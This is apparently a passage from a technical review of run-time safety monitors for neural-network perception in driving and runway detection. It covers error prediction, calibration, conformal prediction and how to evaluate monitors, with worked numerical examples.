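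The mAP label accounts for false detections, which the missed-object label does not, but it can hide a dangerous miss. Suppose a frame contains ten vehicles and one pedestrian, and the detector finds every vehicle but not the pedestrian. The average precision is 1 for vehicles and 0 for people, so the mAP is 0.5. Yatbaz and colleagues counted a frame as an error only if its mAP was below 0.5, so they would label this frame error-free. They describe a real frame that was labelled error-free although the detector had missed a cyclist, which could have led to a crash.

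The threshold also affects how hard errors are to predict. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.7 on KITTI with another detector, YOLOv8, lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.64.

The group switched to missed objects when it began working on detectors that use lidar, a laser scanner that measures the surroundings as a cloud of points. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) got an AUROC of 0.933 from a middle layer and 0.892 from the last layer on the NuScenes dataset. They had expected earlier layers to do better because lidar data are so sparse.

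A label based on any missed object gives a parked car far behind the vehicle the same importance as a child just ahead. *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only objects near the vehicle, and TRIM counts only road users in the path ahead. All results below are for the CenterPoint detector on NuScenes.

| Year | What counts as an error | Best AUROC |
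| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Any missed object, in any direction | 0.933 |
| 2024 | A missed object in an ellipse of 50 by 20 metres around the vehicle | 0.809 |
| 2026 | A missed road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead | 0.704 |

The monitors and matching rules also differ, so the area is not the only reason for the decline. But a detector is likely to miss something in a busy scene, so a monitor can probably do well on the broadest label just by recognising such scenes. The result is worst for the corridor, which is closest to the information a driving system needs.

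TRIM summarises the activations of four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, because an object often disappears from view gradually. This raised the AUROC only from 0.686 to 0.704. To catch 95% of error frames, TRIM had to flag 76% of the error-free ones, and at 99% it barely distinguished the two groups. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend TRIM only as a supplement to other evidence. Using the detector's highest confidence score to predict errors was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher maximum scores.

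### Scarce errors and faulty annotations

The better the detector, the fewer errors there are to train and test the error predictor. In the 2024 camera study by Yatbaz and colleagues, the miss rates for one detector on KITTI are all multiples of 1/98, which suggests that the test set contained 98 error frames. If a monitor misses 48 of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 39% to 59%.

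Developers can create more examples of errors by degrading images they have already labelled. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a monitor trained on images transformed in ways that leave the annotations valid. The monitor estimates how many objects the detector is finding and how many false alarms it is raising under the current conditions, such as blur or fog, rather than predicting a single score. However, artificial fog may differ from real fog and cause different errors.

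Because errors are scarce, annotation mistakes also do more damage. Suppose the detector misses an object in 5% of frames, and annotation mistakes make 2% of the remaining frames look like errors. Out of every 1,000 frames, 50 are real errors and 19 are false ones, so 28% of the frames marked as errors are mislabelled. It is more dangerous when the annotators and the detector both overlook a pedestrian, because the frame then counts as error-free and the error predictor learns to accept similar frames.

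Keser and Knoll show two KITTI frames in which LFA raised an alarm and the annotators had left out distant vehicles in one and a bicycle in the other. Keser and Knoll suggest that LFA can identify gaps in perception that the annotations hide. But the detector had found those objects, so their absence from the annotations does not justify the alarms.

### A warning for the whole frame

An LFA alarm indicates that the detector has probably missed something, but not what or where. The controller cannot distinguish a missed parked car in the distance from a missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path, so it has to treat the whole frame as unreliable.

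A survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, also describes an object-level method, which trains a second network on objects the detector missed so that it can find similar ones. This gives the controller the locations of possible missed objects, but the second network works much like another object detector and adds similar complexity.

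A simpler option is to limit the warning to one important class. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) describes a monitor that flags images in which a detector is likely to miss people. The monitor compares the detector's features with those of a visual foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of images. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of people the detector found rose from 64.3% to 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted, so it still missed about one person in six.

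### Error prediction in unfamiliar conditions

An error predictor is also learned, so it may fail on unfamiliar inputs, where the DNN is also more likely to fail. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes them reliable, and using a trained network as the monitor loses some of that advantage.

Keser and Knoll tested LFA only on images from the dataset used to train it. In their 2024 camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues also tested error predictors on a different dataset, training them on KITTI and testing them on BDD100K, and the reverse. The AUROC fell to between 0.33 and 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One predictor missed more than 99% of the error frames, while several others flagged nearly every frame. The predictors that used pooled statistics did best, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.67, perhaps because whole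 activation maps contain more detail specific to one dataset.

Rahman and colleagues got better results with pooled statistics when they changed datasets, with AUROCs ranging from 0.59 to 0.86. In the weakest case, the alarm caught 81% of the frames with low mAP. By the inequality above, it must also have flagged at least 28% of the other frames.

Zimmermann and Holzbach report that their method still worked well on six kinds of unfamiliar images. They argue that the two sets of features diverge when an image is unfamiliar to either network, which would make the monitor reject it. However, the images came from COCO-O, which includes sketches and paintings, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would handle a dirty lens or fog on a road.

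An error predictor needs to be tested under new conditions as well as on new recordings. *FARM* (2026) applies supervised introspection to a robot's internal predictions and reports an AUROC of 0.86 on held-out recordings. Those recordings came from the same seven tasks as the training data, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a new task.

Developers can add an unsupervised activation monitor that rejects frames unlike the training data before the system uses the error predictor's score. The two checks are not independent, because both use activations from the same DNN and both fail under feature collapse.

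## Turning scores into calibrated confidence levels

A distance of 7.3 between a new input and the reference data may be typical of correct outputs in one DNN but exceed every distance that developers recorded in another. A mismatch in three neurons is no easier to interpret. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) points out that low scores seem to go with higher confidence, but their absolute values do not quantify it.

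### Counting errors at similar scores

Histogram binning is the most direct way to turn a score into a confidence level. Engineers group the calibration outputs into bins by score, then use the share of correct outputs in each bin as the confidence level for new outputs whose scores fall in that bin. Suppose the score is a distance, and the bin from 7 to 8 contains 400 calibration outputs, of which 392 are correct. A new output with a distance of 7.3 then gets a confidence level of 392 / 400 = 0.98.

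The count of 8 errors is partly due to chance, so the estimate needs an interval. The 95% exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval for the error rate is 0.87% to 3.90%. If the true rate were 3.90%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing 8 errors or fewer, and if it were 0.87%, only a 2.5% chance of seeing 8 or more. The confidence level could plausibly be anywhere from 0.961 to 0.991. If the system requires 0.97, the estimate of 0.98 is high enough but the lower limit is not, and a cautious designer would reject the output. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) compares this interval with two more general bounds and finds it significantly tighter at both low and high thresholds.

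Narrow bins group outputs that are more alike, but each bin contains fewer of them. If a bin has 40 outputs and no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is still 8.8%. Bins of equal width also leave few calibration outputs at very large distances, where a reliable estimate matters most. Isotonic regression chooses the bin boundaries from the data and ensures that the confidence level never rises as the distance grows.

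Engineers can check the result on further labelled data by grouping outputs with similar confidence levels and comparing the average level in each group with the share that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap. If 900 outputs have a level of 0.98 and 97% are correct, while 100 have a level of 0.70 and 50% are correct, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029 and the MCE is 0.20. The ECE can therefore be small even when a small group has a large gap.

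Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues compared the calibration of five methods on CIFAR-10 in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*. Averaging the softmax values of seven separately trained DNNs gave the best calibration. Two methods that train a DNN to estimate its own uncertainty often gave low confidence to correct outputs. Softmax values were much better calibrated in a small six-layer DNN than in the larger VGG-16.

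### Combining a distance and an introspection score

Binning becomes impractical with several scores, because ten bins for each of two scores make 100 combinations to fill. Logistic regression needs only one coefficient per score. For a distance d and an error predictor's score u, it estimates

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁·d + b₂·u)))

Engineers fit the three coefficients to calibration data in which each output is marked right or wrong. If the fit gives b₀ = 5.2, b₁ = −0.5 and b₂ = −3, the confidence levels are:

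| | Low error score (u = 0.2) | High error score (u = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance 4.0 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Distance 7.3 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The same distance of 7.3 gives very different confidence levels depending on the other score. The formula assumes that the log-odds change linearly with each score, so the result still needs the check with bins.

A second score helps only if it contains information that the first does not. Suppose each score follows a normal distribution, and its averages for correct outputs and errors are 1.5 standard deviations apart. Either score alone then has an AUC of 0.856. The gain from combining them depends on how strongly they are correlated within each group:

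| Correlation between the scores | AUC of the combination |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | 0.890 |
| 0.9 | 0.862 |

If two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the second is hardly worth computing. For example, the largest softmax value and a distance between softmax vectors are nearly interchangeable, while an image brightness check and an error predictor are more likely to differ. Correlation measured on ordinary calibration data can also understate how much the scores overlap, because it does not reveal feature collapse.

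*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) combines many such signals in an "audit model". This model uses the input itself, its distance from the training data, softmax values and activations from the second-to-last layer to predict whether a classifier is right. It can be a logistic regression, a set of decision trees or a neural network.

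The logistic method is called Platt scaling when it is applied to a single score. For softmax values, a common alternative is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T chosen on calibration data. With T = 2, the made-up runway classifier's logits of 4, 2 and 0.5 produce a softmax value of 0.65 for "runway" instead of 0.86. None of these methods guarantees calibration once the distribution of inputs changes.

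### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a required error rate and returns a set of labels that meets it. The version suited to DNNs is inductive conformal prediction, also called split conformal prediction, which trains the DNN only once. It has five steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score α(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits input x, such as the number of nearest neighbours with a different label.
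2. Compute this score for each of the n calibration inputs with its correct label.
3. For a new input x, compute α(x, y) for every possible label y.
4. Give each label a p-value, p(y) = (number of calibration scores at least as large as α(x, y), plus 1) / (n + 1).
5. Choose a significance level ε and keep every label whose p-value is above ε.

The set then contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. The score of the new input with its correct label is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so its p-value is at most ε with a probability of at most ε. The "plus 1" in the formula counts the new input. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*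 (2023) proves that, if there are no ties, the probability that the set contains the correct label is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(n + 1), so the sets don't contain it much more often than required.

The argument does not require a good DNN or a good score. A poor score makes the sets larger, not less valid.

Here is an example with 999 calibration images and three classes:

| Label | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
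| --- | --- | --- |
| Runway | 40 | 0.041 |
| Highway | 2 | 0.003 |
| Taxiway | 0 | 0.001 |

The prediction set contains "runway" and "highway" at a significance level of ε = 0.002, only "runway" at ε = 0.01, and no labels at ε = 0.05. With 999 calibration images, no p-value can be below 1/1,000, so the method cannot exclude any label at a significance level below 0.001.

### High confidence with low credibility

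Two numbers summarise these sets. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, here 1 − 0.003 = 0.997. Credibility is the largest p-value, here 0.041.

The high confidence means that the alternatives to "runway" fit very badly. The low credibility means that "runway" fits badly too, since only 40 of the 999 calibration images fitted their own correct label as badly or worse. An image of something that belongs to none of the classes typically produces this combination, because one label usually fits less badly than the others. A familiar image that is hard to classify produces higher credibility and lower confidence. For example, if "runway" and "highway" had p-values of 0.60 and 0.45, credibility would be 0.60 and confidence only 0.55.

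*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives an example in which a flower's species is predicted with 96% confidence but only 8% credibility. The tutorial recommends reporting credibility to protect against overconfidence when an object is unusual.

Low credibility on a single image is still weak evidence of unfamiliar conditions. For familiar inputs, the probability of credibility falling below a given threshold is less than that threshold, according to *Conformal Predictors for Compound Activity Prediction* (2016). Up to 4% of ordinary images could therefore score as low as this one, or about one per second at 30 images per second. Low credibility on many consecutive images is much stronger evidence.

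To get a confidence level, engineers can calibrate two scores, credibility and conformal confidence, with logistic regression. Calibration is needed because a conformal confidence of 0.997 for "runway" is not the probability that "runway" is correct.

### Set size and alarms in experiments

Boursinos and Koutsoukos built a monitor that accepts an output if the prediction set contains one label and raises an alarm if it contains several. It reports an empty set separately, as a possible sign of an out-of-distribution input. In their 2020 study, the classifiers were right on 96.5% of the German traffic signs and 86.8% of the test inputs from the robot with 24 ultrasound sensors.

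| Task and nonconformity score | ε = 0.01: correct label missing | ε = 0.01: several labels | ε = 0.02: correct label missing | ε = 0.02: several labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs, neighbours | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Signs, softmax margin | 0.9% | 7.1% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Robot, neighbours | 0.9% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 51.4% |
| Robot, class centroids | 0.9% | 93.9% | 1.0% | 93.4% |

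The correct label was missing about as often as ε allows for both the good classifier and the weaker one. The weaker one raised more alarms, because a classifier that is wrong on 13% of inputs can meet a 1% target only by returning several labels most of the time.

Conformal prediction guarantees the error rate ε, here 1%, only as an average over all inputs, including those that the monitor rejects. It does not guarantee that rate for sets with one label, although Boursinos and Koutsoukos describe such a set as a confident prediction with an error rate of ε. With class centroids, at most 6.1% of the robot's inputs had a single label. If all the sets that missed the true label (0.9% of inputs) were among them, 0.9 / 6.1 = 15% of the accepted outputs would be wrong. The study does not report the actual figure. Engineers need to measure the error rate among accepted outputs separately, for instance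 by binning.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos's follow-up used features trained for comparing inputs. At ε = 0.02, these features cut the robot's alarms from 55.9% to 13.4% when the score was based on class centroids, but produced several labels for every input when it was based on neighbours. Tied scores probably explain the neighbour result. The neighbour score cannot exceed the number of neighbours, which was 20 here. If 6% of the calibration inputs scored 20, every label of every new input would get a p-value of at least 0.06, so none could be excluded at ε = 0.02.

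In an example from the follow-up, the set for a 60 km/h sign shrank as ε increased. It contained the limits 50, 60 and 80 at ε = 0.001, 50 and 60 at 0.004, and only 60 from 0.006 to 0.0124. If the set was empty above that range, the sign had a credibility of about 0.012 even though the label was right, so low credibility does not imply an error.

The pair also found that the method performs worse on sequences, because a single frame may contain only part of the information. They improved the results by querying the sensors until only one label remained. However, each query is another chance to exclude the correct label, so ε no longer bounds the error rate of the final answer.

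### Probability intervals from Venn predictors

Venn predictors return probabilities instead of sets. In the inductive version, engineers sort the calibration data into categories of similar inputs. The monitor places each new input in one of these categories and estimates the probability of each label from the labels already there. Since the new input's own label is unknown, the monitor considers both possibilities. If the category contains N calibration inputs, N_j of them with label j, the interval for that label is

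N_j / (N + 1) to (N_j + 1) / (N + 1)

With 392 runways among 400 images, "runway" gets a probability of 0.978 to 0.980.

The Venn interval is far narrower than the exact binomial interval of 0.961 to 0.991 for the same counts. It reflects only the unknown label of one new input, and its width is always 1 / (N + 1). It does not account for random variation in the sample of 400 images, so its lower end is unsuitable as a safety margin.

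In *Reliable Probability Intervals For Classification Using Inductive Venn Predictors*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) formed the categories from distances between learned features. One version grouped inputs by the majority label of their neighbours, and another by the nearest class centroid. They also split these groups by how many neighbours disagreed or by the distance to the centroid. For comparison, they built categories from softmax values.

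On traffic signs, the distance-based categories were 99.6% to 99.8% accurate, compared with 99.1% to 99.4% for softmax. The ECE was at most 0.011 for every version. On network traffic from an infected thermostat, categories based on neighbours raised accuracy from about 83% to 93.5%, while those based on centroids lowered it to 79.4%.

Splitting the categories usually increased the worst calibration gap (MCE). For centroids on traffic signs, the MCE rose from 0.004 to 0.5. Small categories are the likely cause, because the MCE gives a group with one output as much weight as a group with a thousand.

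### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the correct label, and conformal prediction guarantees it only on average. Like test accuracy, this average can be high even when results in haze are poor. If one calibration image in ten is hazy, a monitor with 95% coverage could cover 99% of clear images and only 59% of hazy ones. Zhou and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a model has memorised 90% of the population. It achieves 90% coverage, but its sets are wrong for all of the remaining 10%, the only inputs for which they matter.

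Coverage for every individual input is generally impossible without strong assumptions or uselessly large sets. Engineers can achieve coverage for each class or condition by calibrating each one separately, but this requires far more data. At ε = 0.01, each group needs at least 99 calibration inputs before the method can exclude anything, so 43 traffic signs need at least 4,257. Boursinos and Koutsoukos had about 4,800 calibration images in all, so the rarer signs would probably have had too few.

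The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas an engineer has only one. With 999 calibration inputs and ε = 0.05, the true rate at which a monitor misses the correct label has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. To be 95% sure that this monitor's miss rate is below 5%, the engineer would have to lower ε to about 0.039. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this stricter kind of guarantee, which requires independent data.

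That paper also describes how acting on the result can invalidate the guarantee. Safety margins computed by conformal prediction change the control policy, and the new policy changes the data. For example, a car that slows down after every alarm will record different images from the car that collected the calibration data. Video violates exchangeability even without this effect, because consecutive frames are very similar.

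### Conformal boxes around a runway

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard conformal method to two small YOLO detectors. The landing system's next stage crops the image to the detected box and looks for the runway's corners, so the box must enclose the whole runway.

The nonconformity score measures how far the runway extends beyond each side of the predicted box. If the left side of the runway extends at most 10 pixels beyond the box in 92.5% of calibration images, the system moves the left side of every new box outwards by 10 pixels. Allowing a 7.5% failure rate on each of the four sides keeps the total failure rate at or below 30%, for a target coverage of 70%. A variant expands the box in proportion to its width and height.

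Measured coverage was 73.9% to 77.1%, and the expansion averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. The unmodified detectors located the runway accurately but rarely enclosed all of it. Their original boxes scored about 1% on a version of average precision that counts only boxes enclosing the entire runway, while the expanded boxes scored 53% to 57%.

A target of 70% is low for a landing system, because nearly a third of the boxes may cut off part of the runway. A 99% target would allow an error rate of only 0.25% per side, which requires at least 399 calibration images and would make the margins depend on the few worst ones. The method also gives no confidence level for individual images, since a hazy image gets the same margin in pixels as a clear one. It still assumes exchangeability, and Zouzou and colleagues state that the guarantee relies on calibration data that match the conditions of use.

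### Coverage after conditions change

Good coverage before a distribution shift does not reliably predict coverage after it. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is a case study of tabular data from around the COVID-19 pandemic. With a target of 90%, coverage was between 83.6% and 99.9% on validation data but ranged from 12% to 100% on later test data.

The paper cites a result that coverage cannot fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions. If one image in ten comes from a new condition and the rest are unchanged, overall coverage falls by at most ten percentage points, but coverage within the new condition could still be zero.

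Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration inputs that are more common in the new conditions than in the calibration data, as *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) explains. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 calibration images are hazy, but half the images in operation will be. Each hazy image gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.56. The weighted data match the expected mix, but they are only as informative as about 360 equally weighted images. Engineers must also know the new proportions, and no weight can compensate for a condition missing from the calibration data.

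If unlabelled images from the new environment are available, the DNN's own outputs can serve as labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) do this in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, but partly randomise the labels when the classifier is uncertain. Their method reduced the loss of coverage on three image collections but produced larger prediction sets. The lower bound they prove on coverage depends on the classifier's loss on the original data and on the size of the change, so it guarantees little when the change is large.

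Zhou and colleagues' method requires labels from the new environment, some to train the audit model and the rest to calibrate the prediction sets. In one test, a tumour classifier trained on images from one hospital received 10% of its images from another. They estimated its reliability on each image as the share of correct outputs among the 50 nearest images in a separate labelled set. Standard conformal prediction reached its 90% target overall, but covered the images with unreliable outputs too rarely. The audit model improved coverage on those images while keeping the prediction sets about as small. Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 200 to 2,000 labelled images and say its main limitation is that it depends on a good audit model, especially when labels are very scarce.

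Another method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts ε each time the correct answer arrives. In the COVID-19 study, it recovered average coverage, but the prediction sets became much less informative. An aircraft on approach would rarely receive the correct answers in time to use this method.

### Choosing a threshold

If confidence levels are calibrated, designers can set the threshold for accepting an output by comparing the harm of an error with that of an unnecessary fallback. If an error is 100 times as harmful, accepting an output is better only when its probability of being wrong is below 1/100, so the threshold is 0.99.

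Many monitors instead set the threshold from a limit on false alarms. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for small embedded devices, keeps false alarms on clean data within a set limit and then looks for alarms that persist. A per-image limit can be misleading because false alarms add up over many images. At 30 images per second, a one-minute approach contains 1,800 images, so a 1% false-alarm rate means 18 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the approach below 5%, the per-image limit would have to be about 0.003%. A conformal p-value that small requires at least about 36,000 calibration inputs.

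*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that accumulates evidence over time and uses a threshold that limits the probability of any false alarm during a whole episode. The monitor checks a learned function meant to show that a controller keeps a system safe; it does not check a classifier's output.

Developers can also choose the threshold that works best on labelled examples, but those examples may not include the real threat. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* tested how much this omission matters, using 24 combinations of image collection, DNN and monitor. The monitors included the Mahalanobis distance, activation boxes and the largest softmax value. Each faced nine threats: three sets of novel classes, three kinds of image degradation and three attacks. The researchers chose thresholds in four ways: using familiar data alone, or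 adding the target threat, the other eight threats, or all nine.

Thresholds worked best when the researchers chose them using examples of the target threat, and they conclude that comparable results cannot be expected without such examples. Adding the other eight threats to the familiar data instead lowered one measure of balanced performance and made no significant difference to another. In one example they examined, the varied threats spread out the scores of both correct and incorrect outputs, which moved the threshold away from its best position.

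A monitor's behaviour also depends on which metric developers maximise. If 90% of the examples are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.95. Maximising F1 produced such monitors in 116 of 864 early experiments. The researchers then either balanced the data or used the g-mean, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct outputs accepted. Monitors tuned for F1 on balanced data rejected more errors, while those tuned for the g-mean accepted more correct outputs.

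For unknown threats, the study recommends choosing thresholds using familiar data and the g-mean. If a safety analysis has identified a specific threat, such as blur, developers should add examples of only that threat. The comparisons use rankings and significance tests, so they show that thresholds chosen without examples of the threat perform worse, but not how many more errors a particular monitor would accept.

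## How many errors the monitors catch and what they cost

A stricter threshold makes a monitor accept fewer errors but reject more correct outputs, so no single number can describe how well the monitor performs. Engineers need to know at least how many errors it catches, how many it misses and how many of the DNN's correct outputs it rejects.

### Three measures and a baseline

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed a measure for each. Let f(x) be the DNN's output and Ω(x) the correct answer, and let m(x) be 1 if the monitor rejects the output and 0 if it accepts it. For n labelled test inputs, the simplest versions are:

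Safety gain: SG = (1/n) · Σ [f(x_i) ≠ Ω(x_i) and m(x_i) = 1]

Residual hazard: RH = (1/n) · Σ [f(x_i) ≠ Ω(x_i) and m(x_i) = 0]

Availability cost: AC = (1/n) · Σ [f(x_i) = Ω(x_i) and m(x_i) = 1]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a DNN makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the monitor rejects 60 of the errors and 90 correct outputs. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.04 and the availability cost 0.09. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the DNN's error rate, here 0.10. Recall, the share of errors caught, is the safety gain divided by the error rate, or 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%. The false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs, or 0.09 / 0.90 = 10%.

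These versions count all errors equally, however serious they are.

The same three numbers show whether the monitor does better than chance. The monitor in the example rejects SG + AC = 15% of outputs. Rejecting 15% at random would catch about 15% of the errors and leave the error rate among accepted outputs at 10%. The monitor catches 60% of the errors, which lowers that rate to RH / (1 − SG − AC) = 40 / 850 = 4.7%.

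*Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) plots this error rate against the share of outputs accepted at every possible threshold. The resulting risk-coverage curve is flat when outputs are rejected at random. In the paper's example, a monitor used the largest softmax value to judge a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar photographs. The curve fell as the monitor accepted fewer images, but it never reached zero because the DNN had misclassified some of the images with the highest softmax values.

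### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Much of the research on monitors measures how well they recognise OOD inputs, not how many errors they catch. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that even methods meant for both tasks are usually evaluated on each separately. Guérin and colleagues tested whether recognising OOD inputs well would make a system safe. They used the same 27 datasets and two types of DNN as in their test of box monitors. Each dataset combined ordinary test images with OOD ones. The OOD images contained novel classes in nine datasets, had changed brightness, blur or coarser pixels in another nine, and were produced by standard attacks in the remaining nine.

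They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image to reject every OOD image and accept every familiar one. For novel classes, its median recall of errors was below 0.93, so in at least half of these tests it missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse on altered and attacked images.

The missed errors are those the DNN makes on familiar images. The detector also rejects outputs that are correct even though the image is unfamiliar. Both effects appear with the DNN mentioned earlier, which was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and on 55.2% of those brightened by a factor of three. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, the perfect detector would have these results:

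| Images | Errors | Correct outputs | Perfect OOD detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 ordinary | 63 | 937 | Accepts all |
| 1,000 brightened | 448 | 552 | Rejects all |

The monitor catches 448 of 511 errors (88%), but more than half of its alarms are false. Alarms on inputs from novel classes are never false, because the DNN cannot correctly identify a class it was not trained on.

The recall also depends on how common unfamiliar images are. If only 100 of 10,000 images show a novel class, the same DNN makes 100 errors on them and about 624 on the rest. The perfect detector then catches 14% of the errors. Tests with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images can therefore make OOD detection look much more useful than it would be in ordinary use.

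OOD tests can also favour the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, activation boxes, and four scores computed from the logits. Activation boxes clearly had the highest recall when the monitors were judged on detecting errors, but not when they were judged on detecting OOD images. The researchers conclude that monitors should be tested directly on errors, with OOD images included in the test data. This requires little extra work, since the test images already have labels and the DNN's outputs are easy to compute.

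There is still an argument for rejecting an unfamiliar input that the DNN gets right, because there is no evidence that it will get the next one right. Dario and colleagues call this a precautionary principle. But rejecting a correct output reduces availability, which an OOD test does not measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that larger models, more data and training on outliers all fail to fix the mismatch between what OOD detection methods measure and what they are meant to detect.

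### Results close to chance

Several studies have found monitors that barely beat random rejection. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets. One reconstructs the image, one is a box monitor and one adjusts the softmax values. They scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than chance at recognising out-of-distribution (OOD) images.

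Individual results varied widely. On traffic signs, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in heavy fog. On unaltered traffic signs, the DNN alone scored 0.96, and adding a monitor lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.64 because it rejected some correct outputs. The DNN was small and old-fashioned, and the researchers had to choose some thresholds themselves, so newer monitors may do better.

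Guerin and colleagues tested two simple monitors on a mixture of ordinary photographs and copies with altered brightness. One used the DNN's own features and had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore rejected 22.8% of the images and caught 22.8% of the errors, the same share that random rejection would catch. The other, which used features from an autoencoder, rejected 48.8% of the images and caught 56.8% of the errors.

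In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained four monitors to predict whether a detector would miss an object in a driving image, based on conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. They compared these with a random monitor and judged two of the four to be no better. The comparison is rough because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the reported totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

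Salvi and colleagues' own monitor, which uses rules that people can read, had the lowest availability cost, at 0.014. A monitor can achieve a low availability cost by rejecting almost nothing, and this one rejected only about 3% of the images and caught about 4% of the errors. When only missed cars in the vehicle's path counted as errors, the test contained about 11, and the monitor caught none. Salvi and colleagues conclude that it can improve safety without reducing availability, but these figures support only the claim about availability.

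### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues test three kinds of monitor on the same images in their runway experiment. The position check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach cone. The property check looks for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or edges, and the box monitor compares the detector's activations with recorded ranges. The first two run before the DNN, so the DNN does not process images they reject.

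The test set contains 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one runway. An output counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or reports one that isn't there. To count as correct, a detection must overlap the true runway by at least 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5.

The detector made errors on 20.2% of the images. (The paper also reports that it found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that would mean errors on at least 21.9%, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

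The first three columns of figures below come from Dario and colleagues. The last three are calculations from those figures and do not appear in their paper.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
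| Properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| Position and properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 36.6% | 19.5% |
| Position and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 36.6% | 17.6% |
| Properties and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 35.1% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 48.0% | 17.7% |

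Together, the monitors catch 48.0% of the errors, but they also reject 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same share of images at random would catch about 40.8% of the errors. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted images, compared with 20.2% of all images without any monitor.

The box monitor is by far the most selective. It caught about 88 errors, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would catch about 47. The position check caught about 102, compared with 92 expected from random rejection, and the property check caught about 91, compared with 85. Chance could easily explain these last two differences, especially since images of the same runway are similar and tend to fail together.

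Adding the property check to the other two monitors made almost no difference to the reliability of the accepted images. It rejected a further 13.1% of all images, and 17.6% of those were errors, the same rate as among the images the other two had accepted. On this test set, it therefore did no better than rejecting images at random.

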